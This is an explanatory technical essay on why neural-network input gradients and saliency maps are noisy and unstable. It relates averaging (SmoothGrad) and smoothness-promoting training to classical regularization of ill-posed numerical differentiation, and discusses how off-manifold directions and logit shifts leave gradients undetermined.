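# Why the input gradients of neural networks are unstable, and what smoothing and regularization do for interpretation

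## Input gradients as explanations, and the noise in them

The input gradient of a neural network lists how fast one of the network's outputs changes as each number in its input changes. For an image classifier, it has one entry per pixel value. A picture of those entries, with the large ones bright, is the simplest kind of saliency map, an image showing how important each part of the input is to a prediction. People use these maps to check what a classifier responds to, such as whether it labels a photo "dog" because of the dog or because of the lawn behind it. On ordinary networks the maps look speckled, and they can change sharply when the image changes imperceptibly. The two main remedies are to average many gradients after training and to train the network so that its output varies more smoothly. Both give cleaner maps, but researchers still disagree about whether cleaner maps reveal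 more about the network.

### A network with two pixels

A classifier is a function f that takes the numbers in an input, here pixel values, and returns one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. These raw scores are the logits. A further step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum. Write f_c(x) for the logit of class c on the image x. The input gradient is then

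∇f_c(x) = (∂f_c/∂x₁, ∂f_c/∂x₂, …, ∂f_c/∂x_d),

where d is the number of pixel values. Each entry tells how fast the logit rises when one pixel value rises and all the others stay put.

Take an image of just two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and a network that decides between classes A and B. Give it two hidden units of a very common type, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(0, t): a positive number passes through and a negative one becomes zero. Let the two units be

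h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)
h₂ = max(0, 5x₁ − 5x₂ − 0.52)

and let the logit of A be h₁ + h₂, while the logit of B is 1 whatever the image. On the image (0.60, 0.50) the unit h₁ outputs 1.60. The unit h₂ receives −0.02 and outputs zero. A wins by 1.60 to 1. Close to this image the logit of A is simply x₁ + 2x₂, so the input gradient is (1, 2), and a saliency map would show the right-hand pixel x₂ as twice as important as x₁.

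If we now brighten x₁ by 0.01, the unit h₂ receives 0.03 and switches on. The logit of A rises slightly to 1.64, and the network still classifies the image as A, with a probability of 65.5 per cent, up from 64.6. But near this new image the logit follows a different formula, 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.52, whose gradient is (6, −3). Now x₁ counts for twice as much as x₂, and the entry for x₂ has changed sign.

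Each gradient is the exact derivative at its own point. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the border between regions. The 0.01 step happened to cross one of these borders.

People care about the predicted probability, but differentiating it would give a nearly blank map when the network is very confident. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) shows that the gradient of a softmax probability shrinks to zero as the probability approaches zero or one. Differentiating the logit avoids this problem, but *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the input gradient without changing any prediction.

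Input gradients can also be used to fool a network. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a size limit, so that the network misclassifies it. The usual way to find one is to take the input gradient of the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the loss. Adversarial training uses this attack at each step, searching for the alteration that increases the loss most and then adjusting the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports the effect on accuracy for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 90.9 per cent of clean images and 4.8 per cent of attacked images correctly, while an adversarially trained network classified 80.5 and 54.3 per cent correctly.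 Adversarial training is relevant to saliency maps because the resulting networks tend to have much tidier gradients.

### Where saliency maps came from

The term "saliency map" is older than deep learning and first referred to a different quantity. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained a small network to predict how often a person's eyes were moving from a positron emission tomography scan of the brain. They had only 64 scans, each with 34,863 active voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels). With far more inputs than examples, the learning problem was already ill-posed, so the data alone could not determine which solution was right. They dealt with this by projecting the scans onto the much smaller space spanned by the training scans. They then defined the saliency of a voxel as the change in training error when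 that voxel is removed from the input, and approximated it with a series expansion because retraining the network once per voxel was impractical. The resulting map picked out the visual cortex, in line with other analyses of the same scans. This saliency is based on the error summed over the whole training set, so it is not the gradient of one output on one image.

Later, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defined the "explanation vector" of a data point as the gradient of the predicted class probability at that point. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature raises or lowers the probability, and its size shows how strongly. In the paper's main application, a classifier used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations. The gradients were positive for nine of ten substructures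 already known to be toxic and negative for all five known to detoxify. This is a good result for plain gradients, though it may matter that the classifier was a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, whose output has no kinks.

Baehrens and colleagues also recognized that the gradient can be zero at the centre of a cluster of data, where the class probability can reach its maximum, even though some feature plainly separates the classes. For classifiers without a usable probability, they fitted a smoothed approximation and differentiated that instead. They noted that a wider smoothing window lets the explanation capture coarser structure. Eight years later, researchers used much the same idea to reduce noise in input gradients.

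Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradient explanations to deep image classifiers. They reasoned that in a linear classifier with class score w·x + b, the size of each weight in w measures the importance of the matching pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image, its best linear approximation has the input gradient as its weights. To make a saliency map, they took the absolute value of each gradient entry and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network.

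The maps contained information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. Their network was trained on class labels but not object positions, and the method had a top-five error of 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winning system, which was trained on positions. Each map they displayed was the average of ten maps computed on cropped and mirrored versions of the image, so saliency maps for deep networks involved some smoothing from the beginning.

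### The pixel that would not hold still

The speckle was already a well-known problem when Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) investigated its source in *SmoothGrad*, and their observation has framed the discussion since. They took an image x and added a tiny random disturbance ε, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01. To a human, x and x + ε look the same. They then moved along the straight line between them, x + tε with t running from 0 to 1, and at each step recorded the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one fixed pixel.

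The network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the three derivatives changed significantly along the way. Smilkov and colleagues plotted each derivative as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient at that step. A large percentage change in a small derivative can be negligible next to the other entries, but this scaling shows that the changes here were not. A map could therefore show the pixel as important at one end of the line and unimportant a little further along, even though the images look the same.

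This example covers one pixel in one image along one random direction, so it shows that such swings happen but not how common they are. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for the noise in general. The maps may describe the network faithfully, in which case pixels scattered seemingly at random really are central to its decision. Or the noise may be "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives", which arise naturally because the network was not trained to have smooth derivatives. They favoured the second explanation, which they called a conjecture, and it led them to propose SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

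Judging by the two-pixel network, the alternatives are less opposed than they sound. Its gradients (1, 2) and (6, −3) each correctly describe the network at one point, but either alone would mislead somebody who wants to know why the network outputs A near those points.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that a whole line of methods was based on explanations of the noise that nobody had rigorously verified. To test whether the maps are truthful, they overwrote the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values and trained a network on the modified images. The network's saliency maps were nonzero on the patch, although the patch could not help with the task, so they concluded that the maps can be untruthful.

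It seems that a nonzero gradient on the patch can be accurate even when the patch is useless for the task, because the network may still react to it. Kim and colleagues lean towards something like this view when they suggest that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still lists it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

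### Unstable compared with what?

People call gradients "unstable" for at least three different reasons, and evidence about one of them often gets cited for another.

The moving pixel is a case of instability between nearby inputs, where the network stays fixed and the image shifts a little. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), as restated in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), call an interpretation fragile if someone can construct an input that looks identical to the original and gets the same prediction, but receives a substantially different explanation. Random disturbances, like the one in the SmoothGrad plot, are a milder test than a deliberate search for the worst case.

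The input gradient for a given image can change when the network is retrained. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of one architecture (ResNet18) on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, with different random starting weights. Their validation accuracies were all between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent. For each image, the group computed the average gradient over the 30 networks (the signal) and the standard deviation around it (the noise). The ratio of the signal's overall size to the noise's was about 0.59, so the noise was about 70 per cent larger. In one hand-picked example, an image of a golf ball, the areas highlighted by the different networks' gradients barely overlapped. In a separate comparison, using the same starting weights for every network and leaving only the other randomness in training raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, but the noise was still larger than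 the signal.

Retrained networks also give different predictions for some inputs, which could explain part of that spread. To control for this, Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks and compared gradient maps only where two networks of similar accuracy gave the same class for the same input. They counted how many of the top-ranked features the two maps shared and found that differences remained. On tabular data, random starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than the order of the training examples or dropout (randomly switching off units during training) did. On images, the effects of the three sources were harder to tell apart.

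In the extreme case, classifiers that make the same predictions can have unrelated gradients. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this for any classifier with two classes and any unrelated function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. The paper constructs a second classifier that gives the same label as the original on every input, but whose gradient equals that of g except in an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary. The construction adds a constant to g in each region so that its sign matches the label, which leaves its gradient unchanged. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such extreme pairs. But on German Credit, a dataset for predicting credit risk, Black and colleagues found that models of similar accuracy agreed on average on fewer than two of their five most important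 features.

A remedy for one of these instabilities can leave the others unresolved. SmoothGrad addresses instability across nearby inputs, but Woerl and colleagues found that its maps still vary considerably from one training run to the next. This variation doesn't show that any single map is wrong, because networks that rely on different features should get different maps.

### Looking right and being right

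Faithfulness is how well an attribution (a set of importance scores for one prediction) describes what the network computes, whether or not the result looks sensible. The raw gradient is perfectly faithful in a narrow sense because, as Baehrens and colleagues put it, it follows the given model "precisely by definition". But people usually want to know which features the network relies on for its decision, and an exact local slope may not show that. Faithfulness to the network also differs from truth about the world, so even a perfect attribution map for a tumour classifier would describe the classifier and not necessarily the tumour. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against reading attributions as causal effects, which they become only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

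Visual clarity is a third property, and the easiest to mistake for faithfulness, because a map that highlights the gazelle and not the grass matches how a person would have decided. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth and judged maps by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object and whether maps for two objects in the same image were distinguishable. They also noted that multiplying the gradient by the image, as some methods do, can make a map look sharper, because a black-white edge in the photograph can appear in the map even when the gradient has none.

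Guided Backpropagation is the standard cautionary example. It changes the gradient computation by discarding negative values as they pass back through the ReLU units, and at its best it gave the sharpest maps in the SmoothGrad comparison. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, until no learned weights remained. The plain gradient map changed as the weights were replaced, but the Guided Backpropagation map did not.

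## Differentiation as an ill-posed problem

Long before saliency maps, scientists estimating rates of change from measurements found that tiny measurement errors could cause large errors in the result. From the 1960s, mathematicians developed a general theory of how to handle this problem. Both remedies for noisy input gradients, averaging and training networks to be smoother, closely resemble methods from that theory. Its guarantees apply only partly to networks, because the theory deals with curves measured with error, and a trained network is a function we know exactly.

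### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out that a problem is well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and the solution depends continuously on the data. Continuous dependence means that a small enough change in the data changes the solution only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

Differentiating noisy data fails the third condition. Adding a ripple d·sin(kx) to a curve f(x) changes its values by at most d, but changes its slopes by as much as d·k, and k can be arbitrarily large. With d = 0.0001 and k = 1,000,000, the two curves would look identical on an ordinary plot, yet their slopes would differ by up to 100. Nayak (2019), in *A New Regularization Approach for Numerical Differentiation*, notes that noise can also break the first condition, since a noisy curve may have no derivative.

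Hanke and Scherzer describe a case from industry in *Inverse Problems Light*. To work out how well a material conducts heat at different temperatures, they needed to know how fast the temperature at a sensor was changing. The client's readings were all multiples of 5 °C, so they assumed an error of up to 2.5 °C in each. Dividing the difference between neighbouring readings by the time between them gave a rate that jumped among a few distinct values, although the physics of heat flow guarantees a smooth curve.

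### The best step size

The obvious way to estimate a slope is to measure the curve at two points a distance h apart and divide the difference by h. Shrinking h should make the estimate more accurate, and with perfect data it does. Suppose instead that each measured value f̃ is within d of the true value f, and that the second derivative of f never exceeds M in size. Taylor's theorem gives

f(x + h) = f(x) + h·f′(x) + (h²/2)·f″(z)

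for some point z between x and x + h. So even with perfect data, the estimate (f(x + h) − f(x))/h differs from f′(x) by up to Mh/2, because the curve bends between the two points. The measurement errors can add another 2d to the numerator, and dividing by h turns this into 2d/h. Altogether,

error ≤ Mh/2 + 2d/h.

A smaller step reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the bound's derivative with respect to h to zero gives M/2 = 2d/h², so the bound is smallest at h = 2√(d/M). Both terms then equal √(dM), and the total is 2√(dM).

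With M = 1 and d = 0.0001, the best step is 0.02 and the error is at most 0.02. Shrinking the step to 0.000001 raises the bound to about 200. Even at the best step, the slope is much less accurate than the data, and halving its error requires data four times as accurate.

In *An essay on some problems of approximation theory*, Ramm shows that measuring at equal distances on both sides of x lowers the bound slightly, to √(2dM), or about 0.014 in the example, and proves that no method can do better. The proof uses two shallow arches that start from the same point, one rising to d and the other falling to −d. If every measurement is zero, either arch could be the true curve. Their slopes at the starting point are √(2dM) and −√(2dM), so any single estimate must be wrong by at least √(2dM) for one of them.

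This result requires the limit M on curvature. If we know only that the slope stays below some limit, the arches can be as narrow as we like, and their slopes can reach the limit in both directions no matter how small d is. Ramm concludes that no stable method exists in this case. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) tabulates the best steps for formulas that use more points, and these similarly depend on the noise level and on a bound on some higher derivative.

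### The same fact in frequencies

The derivative of sin(kx) is k·cos(kx). If a curve is written as a sum of waves, differentiating it multiplies each wave's amplitude by its frequency, so fast waves grow much more than slow ones.

The lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) make this precise by treating differentiation as the reverse of integration. On the interval from 0 to 1, integration multiplies the nth wave in a suitable family by 2/((2n − 1)π), so differentiation multiplies it by the reciprocal. An error of 0.0001 in the first wave therefore becomes about 0.00016 in the derivative, while the same error in the hundredth wave becomes about 0.031. The notes call differentiation "moderately" ill-posed because this amplification grows only in proportion to the frequency. In some other problems, such as working out a metal rod's past temperatures from its present ones,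 the amplification grows exponentially, and even a good method may recover only a rough solution.

The frequency view also explains why smoothing helps. Komarov, van Breugel and Kutz (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods*, point out that a slowly varying signal lies mostly in the low frequencies, while noise extends further into the high ones. They argue that all noise-reduction methods are essentially low-pass filters, which keep the low frequencies and damp the high ones. Smoothing therefore depends on the signal being smooth, because a low-pass filter also blurs sharp changes in the signal.

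### Tikhonov regularization and mollification

Regularization replaces an unstable problem with a nearby stable one by adding an assumption. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) describes it as choosing one solution among many using prior assumptions about what the solution is like.

In Tikhonov regularization the assumption is a penalty. Let u be a candidate for the slope, and let A be the operation that integrates u to give back a curve. The method picks the u that minimizes

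‖Au − f̃‖² + α‖u‖².

The first term measures how badly the integrated slope fits the data, and the second measures how large the slope is. The regularization parameter α sets the balance between them. Ramm traces the approach to D. L. Phillips in 1962 and A. N. Tikhonov in 1963, and dates its first use for differentiating data to 1966.

For a single wave of frequency k and height y, integration divides by k, so the quantity to minimize is (u/k − y)² + αu². The minimum is at

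u = k·y / (1 + αk²).

Plain differentiation would multiply y by k. With α = 0.0001, the method multiplies a wave of frequency 10 by 9.9, which is almost right, but it multiplies a wave of frequency 10,000 by only about 1. No wave grows by more than a factor of 50, so small errors in the data can no longer cause arbitrarily large errors in the slope, and Hadamard's third condition is restored. However, the method multiplies every wave by too small a factor, and the error is large at high frequencies.

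Hanke and Scherzer instead penalize the curvature of the fitted curve, which makes the solution a spline, a smooth chain of cubic polynomials. They prove that the error then stays of order √d however closely spaced the measurements are, whereas with the two-point formula, the user has to discard data to keep the step large enough. On the temperature readings, the spline gave a smoothly varying rate. Nayak also describes improving the fit iteratively and stopping early, so that the number of iterations plays the role of α.

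Mollification gets its stability from averaging. It replaces f̃(x) with a weighted average of the values around x, then differentiates the result. The weights form a narrow bump, such as a Gaussian with standard deviation w. Averaging the derivatives, where they exist, gives the same answer, so SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, is a form of mollification. Convolving f̃ with the derivative of the bump is also equivalent, and avoids differentiating the data.

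The error again has two parts. If f″ never exceeds M in size, averaging the slope over a Gaussian neighbourhood of width w shifts it by at most about 0.8·M·w. Data errors of size d add at most about 0.8·d/w. The sum of these bounds is smallest at w = √(d/M). For M = 1 and d = 0.0001, this gives a width of 0.01 and an error of at most 0.016, which is close to Ramm's limit for any method.

So mollification has the same trade-off between bias and instability as the step size did, because too narrow a bump lets the noise through and too wide a bump distorts the answer. *Regularization of linear and nonlinear ill-posed problems by mollification* (Simo Tao Lee, 2020) adds, importantly for saliency maps, that mollification methods try to reconstruct only a smoothed version of the original solution, since instability prevents them from recovering the original itself. The smoothed version approaches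 the original as the bump narrows, but Simo Tao Lee proves that it can do so arbitrarily slowly unless we assume something about how smooth the original is.

The added assumption can also produce features that look like findings. Hoang and Ramm (2007), in *On stable numerical differentiation*, differentiated a noisy version of sin(πt) on the interval from 0 to 1, where the true slopes at the two ends are π and −π. Tikhonov regularization gave an estimated slope of zero at both ends, which was an artefact of the method. Such artefacts could be dangerous in medical imaging, and Melnyk and Neumayer stress that doctors need to know that an abnormality in a reconstructed scan is physically there.

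### Choosing how much to smooth

Someone has to choose α or w, and the theory gives clear advice only when the size of the errors is known.

One option is to fix the parameter in advance as a function of the noise level d. Hoang and Ramm use the rule α = dᵖ/c, where p is between 0 and 1 and c is a constant. As d shrinks, α shrinks more slowly, which is enough for their method's estimate to converge to the true derivative. They add that nobody knows how to choose the best p and c.

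The discrepancy principle uses the data as well. It increases the smoothing until the typical gap between the fitted curve and the measurements is about as large as the measurement error. A closer fit would reproduce noise, and a looser one would discard information in the data. For the temperature readings, Hanke and Scherzer tuned α until the typical gap was 2.5 degrees.

When the noise level is unknown, people use rules that depend only on the data, such as cross-validation, which checks how well a fit to some of the data predicts the rest. These rules can work well in practice, but *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) explains a theorem, the Bakushinskii veto, by which they can converge to the right solution in the worst case only if the problem was stable from the start. Since such a rule has no information about the noise level, it has to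 return the exact solution whenever the data happen to be exact. Its output also has to approach the exact solution along every sequence of data that approaches the exact data. Together, these requirements imply that the exact solution depends continuously on the data, which means the problem was already stable.

### A line with a ripple

Consider the function

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x).

The function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its slope, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. The slope completes a full cycle each time x increases by about 0.0063.

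Averaging with a Gaussian of width w leaves the line's slope at 1 and multiplies a ripple of frequency k by e^(−k²w²/2). The slope of the smoothed function therefore approaches 1 as w increases.

| Width of the average | Range of the slope |
|---|---|
| 0 (no averaging) | −9 to 11 |
| 0.001 | −5.1 to 7.1 |
| 0.002 | −0.35 to 2.35 |
| 0.003 | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 |

At a width of 0.01 the factor is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², so the average returns 1 for all practical purposes.

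Whether 1 is the right answer depends on what f is. If f is a measurement of the line y = x by an instrument accurate to 0.01, then 1 is right and the swings are an artefact. But if we want to know about f itself, its slope at x = 0 is 11, though this describes f only over very short distances. Moving x from 0 to 0.0001 raises f by 0.0011, which matches a slope of 11. Moving x from 0 to 0.1 raises f by about 0.095, which is much closer to the 0.1 expected from a slope of 1.

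### No measurement noise in a trained network

A trained network resembles the second case. Its weights are fixed, so its output is a definite function of the input, and there is no need to estimate the slope by comparing nearby outputs. Backpropagation applies the chain rule through the layers and gives the exact gradient, up to rounding error. Komarov and colleagues stress that this kind of automatic differentiation evaluates derivatives of a known formula and is not a tool for differentiating sampled data.

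In the error bound, d is zero, so the best step and the error are also zero. More precise measurement would not bring the two-pixel network's gradients, (1, 2) and (6, −3), closer together.

The classical problem returns for someone who can only query a network and sees rounded outputs. They have to choose a finite-difference step, but a ReLU network gives them no finite bound M on the second derivative to base it on, because the slope jumps at every kink. Ramm showed that no method can guarantee a stable answer in this situation. People who compute saliency maps usually have the weights, though, and can avoid this problem.

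The frequency analysis of differentiation carries over directly to neural networks. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove that taking a network's gradient amplifies the high-frequency parts of its function, while averaging over perturbed inputs damps them. Together, the two operations form a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range of frequencies set by the width of the perturbation.

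"Frequency" here describes how quickly the output changes as a pixel's value changes, whereas the speckle in a saliency map is variation from one pixel to the next within a single image. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) connects the two with a theorem for data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Roughly, a network whose output changes more sharply has gradients with more fine speckle. On this account the speckle reflects a property of the network, so calling it noise is somewhat misleading.

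### Three things a map could describe

If the gradient is already exact, it is unclear what a smoother map would estimate better. Much of the disagreement about noisy saliency maps seems to arise because people want the maps to estimate different things. There are at least three possibilities: the exact local derivative, the network's behaviour over a neighbourhood of the input, and the relationship between inputs and outputs in the training data.

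Somebody building an adversarial example with a very small change to the image wants the **exact local derivative**, and backpropagation supplies it. The derivative at that image contains no error, although the gradient of a ReLU network jumps between nearby images and one could say that Hadamard's third condition fails with the image as the data. Smoothing the gradient afterwards only adds bias. For the rippled line at x = 0, it replaces the correct 11 with 1. The only useful regularization is to train a different network whose exact derivative varies less, and the gradient map then describes that network.

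A user may care less about infinitesimal changes than about how the network behaves across all images similar to a given one. The gradient of the smoothed function is a reasonable way to define this behaviour. Averaging is then part of what the user wants to measure, and the problem is well-posed for a fixed smoothing width w. If two networks' outputs differ by at most d everywhere, their Gaussian-smoothed gradients differ by at most about 0.8·d/w in length, even though their raw gradients could differ by any amount.

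For measured data, the width depended on the noise level, and the discrepancy principle could set it. A network has no noise level, so the width is just the size of the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and different widths can have different correct answers. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients can give contradictory results when the width changes. They also warn that people are tempted to pick the setting whose map looks the way they think it should.

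Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues describe smoothing after training as explaining a smoother surrogate for the network. They measure the "explanation gap" by comparing how much fine detail the maps of the two functions contain. This gap is an error if the goal is the exact derivative, but it is expected if the goal is to describe the function's behaviour in the neighbourhood of the input.

Some evidence suggests that the fine detail matters little even for inputs close to the image. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) used the gradient to build a linear approximation of the network, then removed the gradient's fine spatial detail and built the approximation again. The error barely changed. This suggests that smoothing can remove much of a map's speckle while the map still describes the network's local behaviour about as well, though the speckle may still be accurate for individual pixels.

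**Dependence in the data.** A chemist may want to know which molecular features make a compound toxic, and a doctor which parts of a scan indicate disease. Both use the network to estimate a relation in the world, and the analogy with noisy measurement is strongest here. Suppose the true relation is y = x and the network has learned x + 0.01·sin(1000x). Its predictions are never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 10. Networks can agree on all the data and still differ in their gradients, so accurate predictions alone don't determine the gradient of the true relation. Estimating that gradient is therefore ill-posed in Hadamard's sense, and regularization has its classical role of adding an assumption about the true relation, usually that it is smooth, to make up for what the data leave undetermined. The assumption can enter after training, through averaging, or during training,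 for instance by adding noise to the inputs, which acts approximately as Tikhonov regularization.

However, the guarantees are much weaker for a network than for a measured curve. Test error measures how often the network is wrong on realistic inputs, but it gives no limit d on how far the output can be from the truth near a given image. Nobody knows M for the relation between pixels and object classes, and it may be very large, since a small detail can separate two species of bird. If the true relation did contain the ripple, averaging would erase it, and no one could detect the mistake from data accurate to only 0.01.

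Success on this target is also weak evidence that a map is faithful to the network. Baehrens and colleagues compared their gradients with known toxic substructures, which tested both the classifier and its explanations against chemistry. A smoothed map could do well on such a test by correcting the network's mistakes, but this would make it a worse description of the network.

A map of the dependence in the data should be blank on the random patch in Kim and colleagues' training images, but a map of the exact local derivative should be blank there only if the network ignores the patch.

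## Why accurate predictions do not fix the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs on the training examples are close to the correct answers. The loss depends only on those outputs, so it constrains the input gradient only through how the outputs differ between examples. It does not constrain the gradient in directions where the examples never differ.

### Data on a line

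Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero in every example, in the test set as well as the training set. Compare two networks that compute

f(x) = x₁
g(x) = x₁ + 100·x₂.

The functions f and g agree on every example, so they have the same training loss and test accuracy. But the gradient is (1, 0) for f and (1, 100) for g. A saliency map would show x₂ as irrelevant to f and as 100 times as important as x₁ to g.

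Both maps accurately describe their own network. Raising x₂ from 0 to 0.01 leaves f unchanged and increases g by 1, and anyone who might give g a slightly unusual input needs to know that. Neither map can show how the correct answer depends on x₂, because the data contain no information about that dependence.

The gradient a network ends up with depends partly on its random starting weights. In a linear network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times the matching input. Since x₂ is always zero, w₂ stays at its random starting value. In a deep, fully connected network, the first-layer weights attached to x₂ also stay where they started, and the trained layers above multiply these random numbers. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would shrink w₂ to zero and so select f. This is Tikhonov's idea of using a penalty to choose among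 functions that the data cannot distinguish.

### Directions that lead away from the data

Many datasets have combinations of features that hardly vary, though few have a feature that is always zero. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and researchers often assume that realistic inputs lie on or near a thin surface in that space, called the data manifold. Moving along the surface turns one realistic image into another. Most directions lead off the surface, and the data hardly vary along them, as with x₂.

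*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient (0.9, 0.1) reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third feature. Everyone pays 40 per cent of their income in taxes, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender looks negligible next to the financial features. The new gradient correctly shows that the score would change enormously if income rose while taxes stayed fixed, but no applicant can make that change.

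The paper also proves a general version for data that fill a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional input space. For any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs everywhere on the surface and has a gradient close to the target. The outputs on the surface determine the d gradient components along it, but the D − d components that point off it can match the target exactly. After rescaling, each of the d components along the surface adds at most 1 to the total squared error, so the mean squared error over all D components is at most d/D. For CIFAR-10 images, which contain 3,072 numbers each, this bound would be about 0.01 if realistic images varied in only 30 directions.

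A finite training set determines even less than the theorem assumes. Between training examples, the output can also ripple along the surface, like the rippled line in the previous section, so even the gradient's components along the surface are uncertain.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax also allows the logit gradients to change without changing the predicted probabilities. If we add the same function t(x) to every logit, every exponential gains a factor e^(t(x)), which cancels when softmax divides by the sum. The gradient of each logit, however, changes from ∇f_c to ∇f_c + ∇t, and t can be any differentiable function. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that an individual logit gradient may be uninformative about the classifier. Unlike the networks in the off-manifold argument, which agree on realistic inputs, the original and modified networks here agree on every possible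 input, including pure static.

Some gradients escape the argument. Gradients of the probabilities do, since the probabilities never change. So does the gradient of the usual classification loss for class i, which is

−∇f_i + Σⱼ p_j∇f_j,

where p_j is the probability of class j. Adding ∇t to each logit gradient changes this by −∇t + ∇t, because the probabilities sum to one. The difference between two logits is also safe, since t drops out in the subtraction. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and, unlike a probability, its gradient need not vanish when the network is very confident. In the two-pixel network the logit of B was constant, so the gradient of A's logit was already the gradient of such a difference.

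Averaging gradients does not fix this problem. If t(x) = 100·x₁, its gradient is the same at every point, so SmoothGrad would return it unchanged. The same is true of g on the line, whose gradient is (1, 100) everywhere.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) applied the shift to VGG19, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet. They set t to ten times the summed activity at the top left position of the last pooling layer. They then made maps with Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heat map from gradients with respect to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In their examples, maps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze", while maps computed from probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the edit, because the derivative of the loss with respect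 to t is zero.

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a fast ripple like those in the previous section can change the loss gradient while barely changing the loss. Loss gradients are also close to zero on confidently classified examples, so even slight randomness from training could swamp them.

### Why gradients have any structure

If a logit gradient can be almost anything, it's odd that the gradient maps of ordinary networks show recognizable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a model of the images. If we treat e^(f_c(x)) as proportional to how likely the image x is among images of class c, the logit gradient points towards images more typical of the class. The more closely this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images, the more structured the gradient should look. Training a classifier doesn't require this resemblance, but it may produce some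 anyway.

To test the idea, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with different terms added to the loss. One term was score matching, which fits the gradient of a model's log-probability to the data and should improve the implicit model. A second was meant to worsen it, and a third penalized large gradients. To rate each implicit model, they started from random inputs, changed them along the gradient to raise the logit of a chosen class, and measured how often a separately trained classifier recognized that class in the results.

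| Added term | Test accuracy (%) | Generated images recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6 | 80.1 |

The networks with better implicit models also had clearer maps. When Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels each map ranked as least important, these networks kept more of their accuracy. Their maps were even better than the ordinary network's own maps at finding pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary network.

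These results support a link between the implicit model and the maps, since the maps got better or worse along with the model. However, the score-matching term includes a penalty on the size of the gradient, and the plain gradient penalty scored highest even though it isn't designed to match the distribution of images. Smoothness might therefore account for much of the improvement. One network's map can also outscore another network's own map, which is a little worrying because it suggests that the maps carry information about photographs in general. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. For anyone who does use them, they recommend networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties.

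### Editing a network to change its maps

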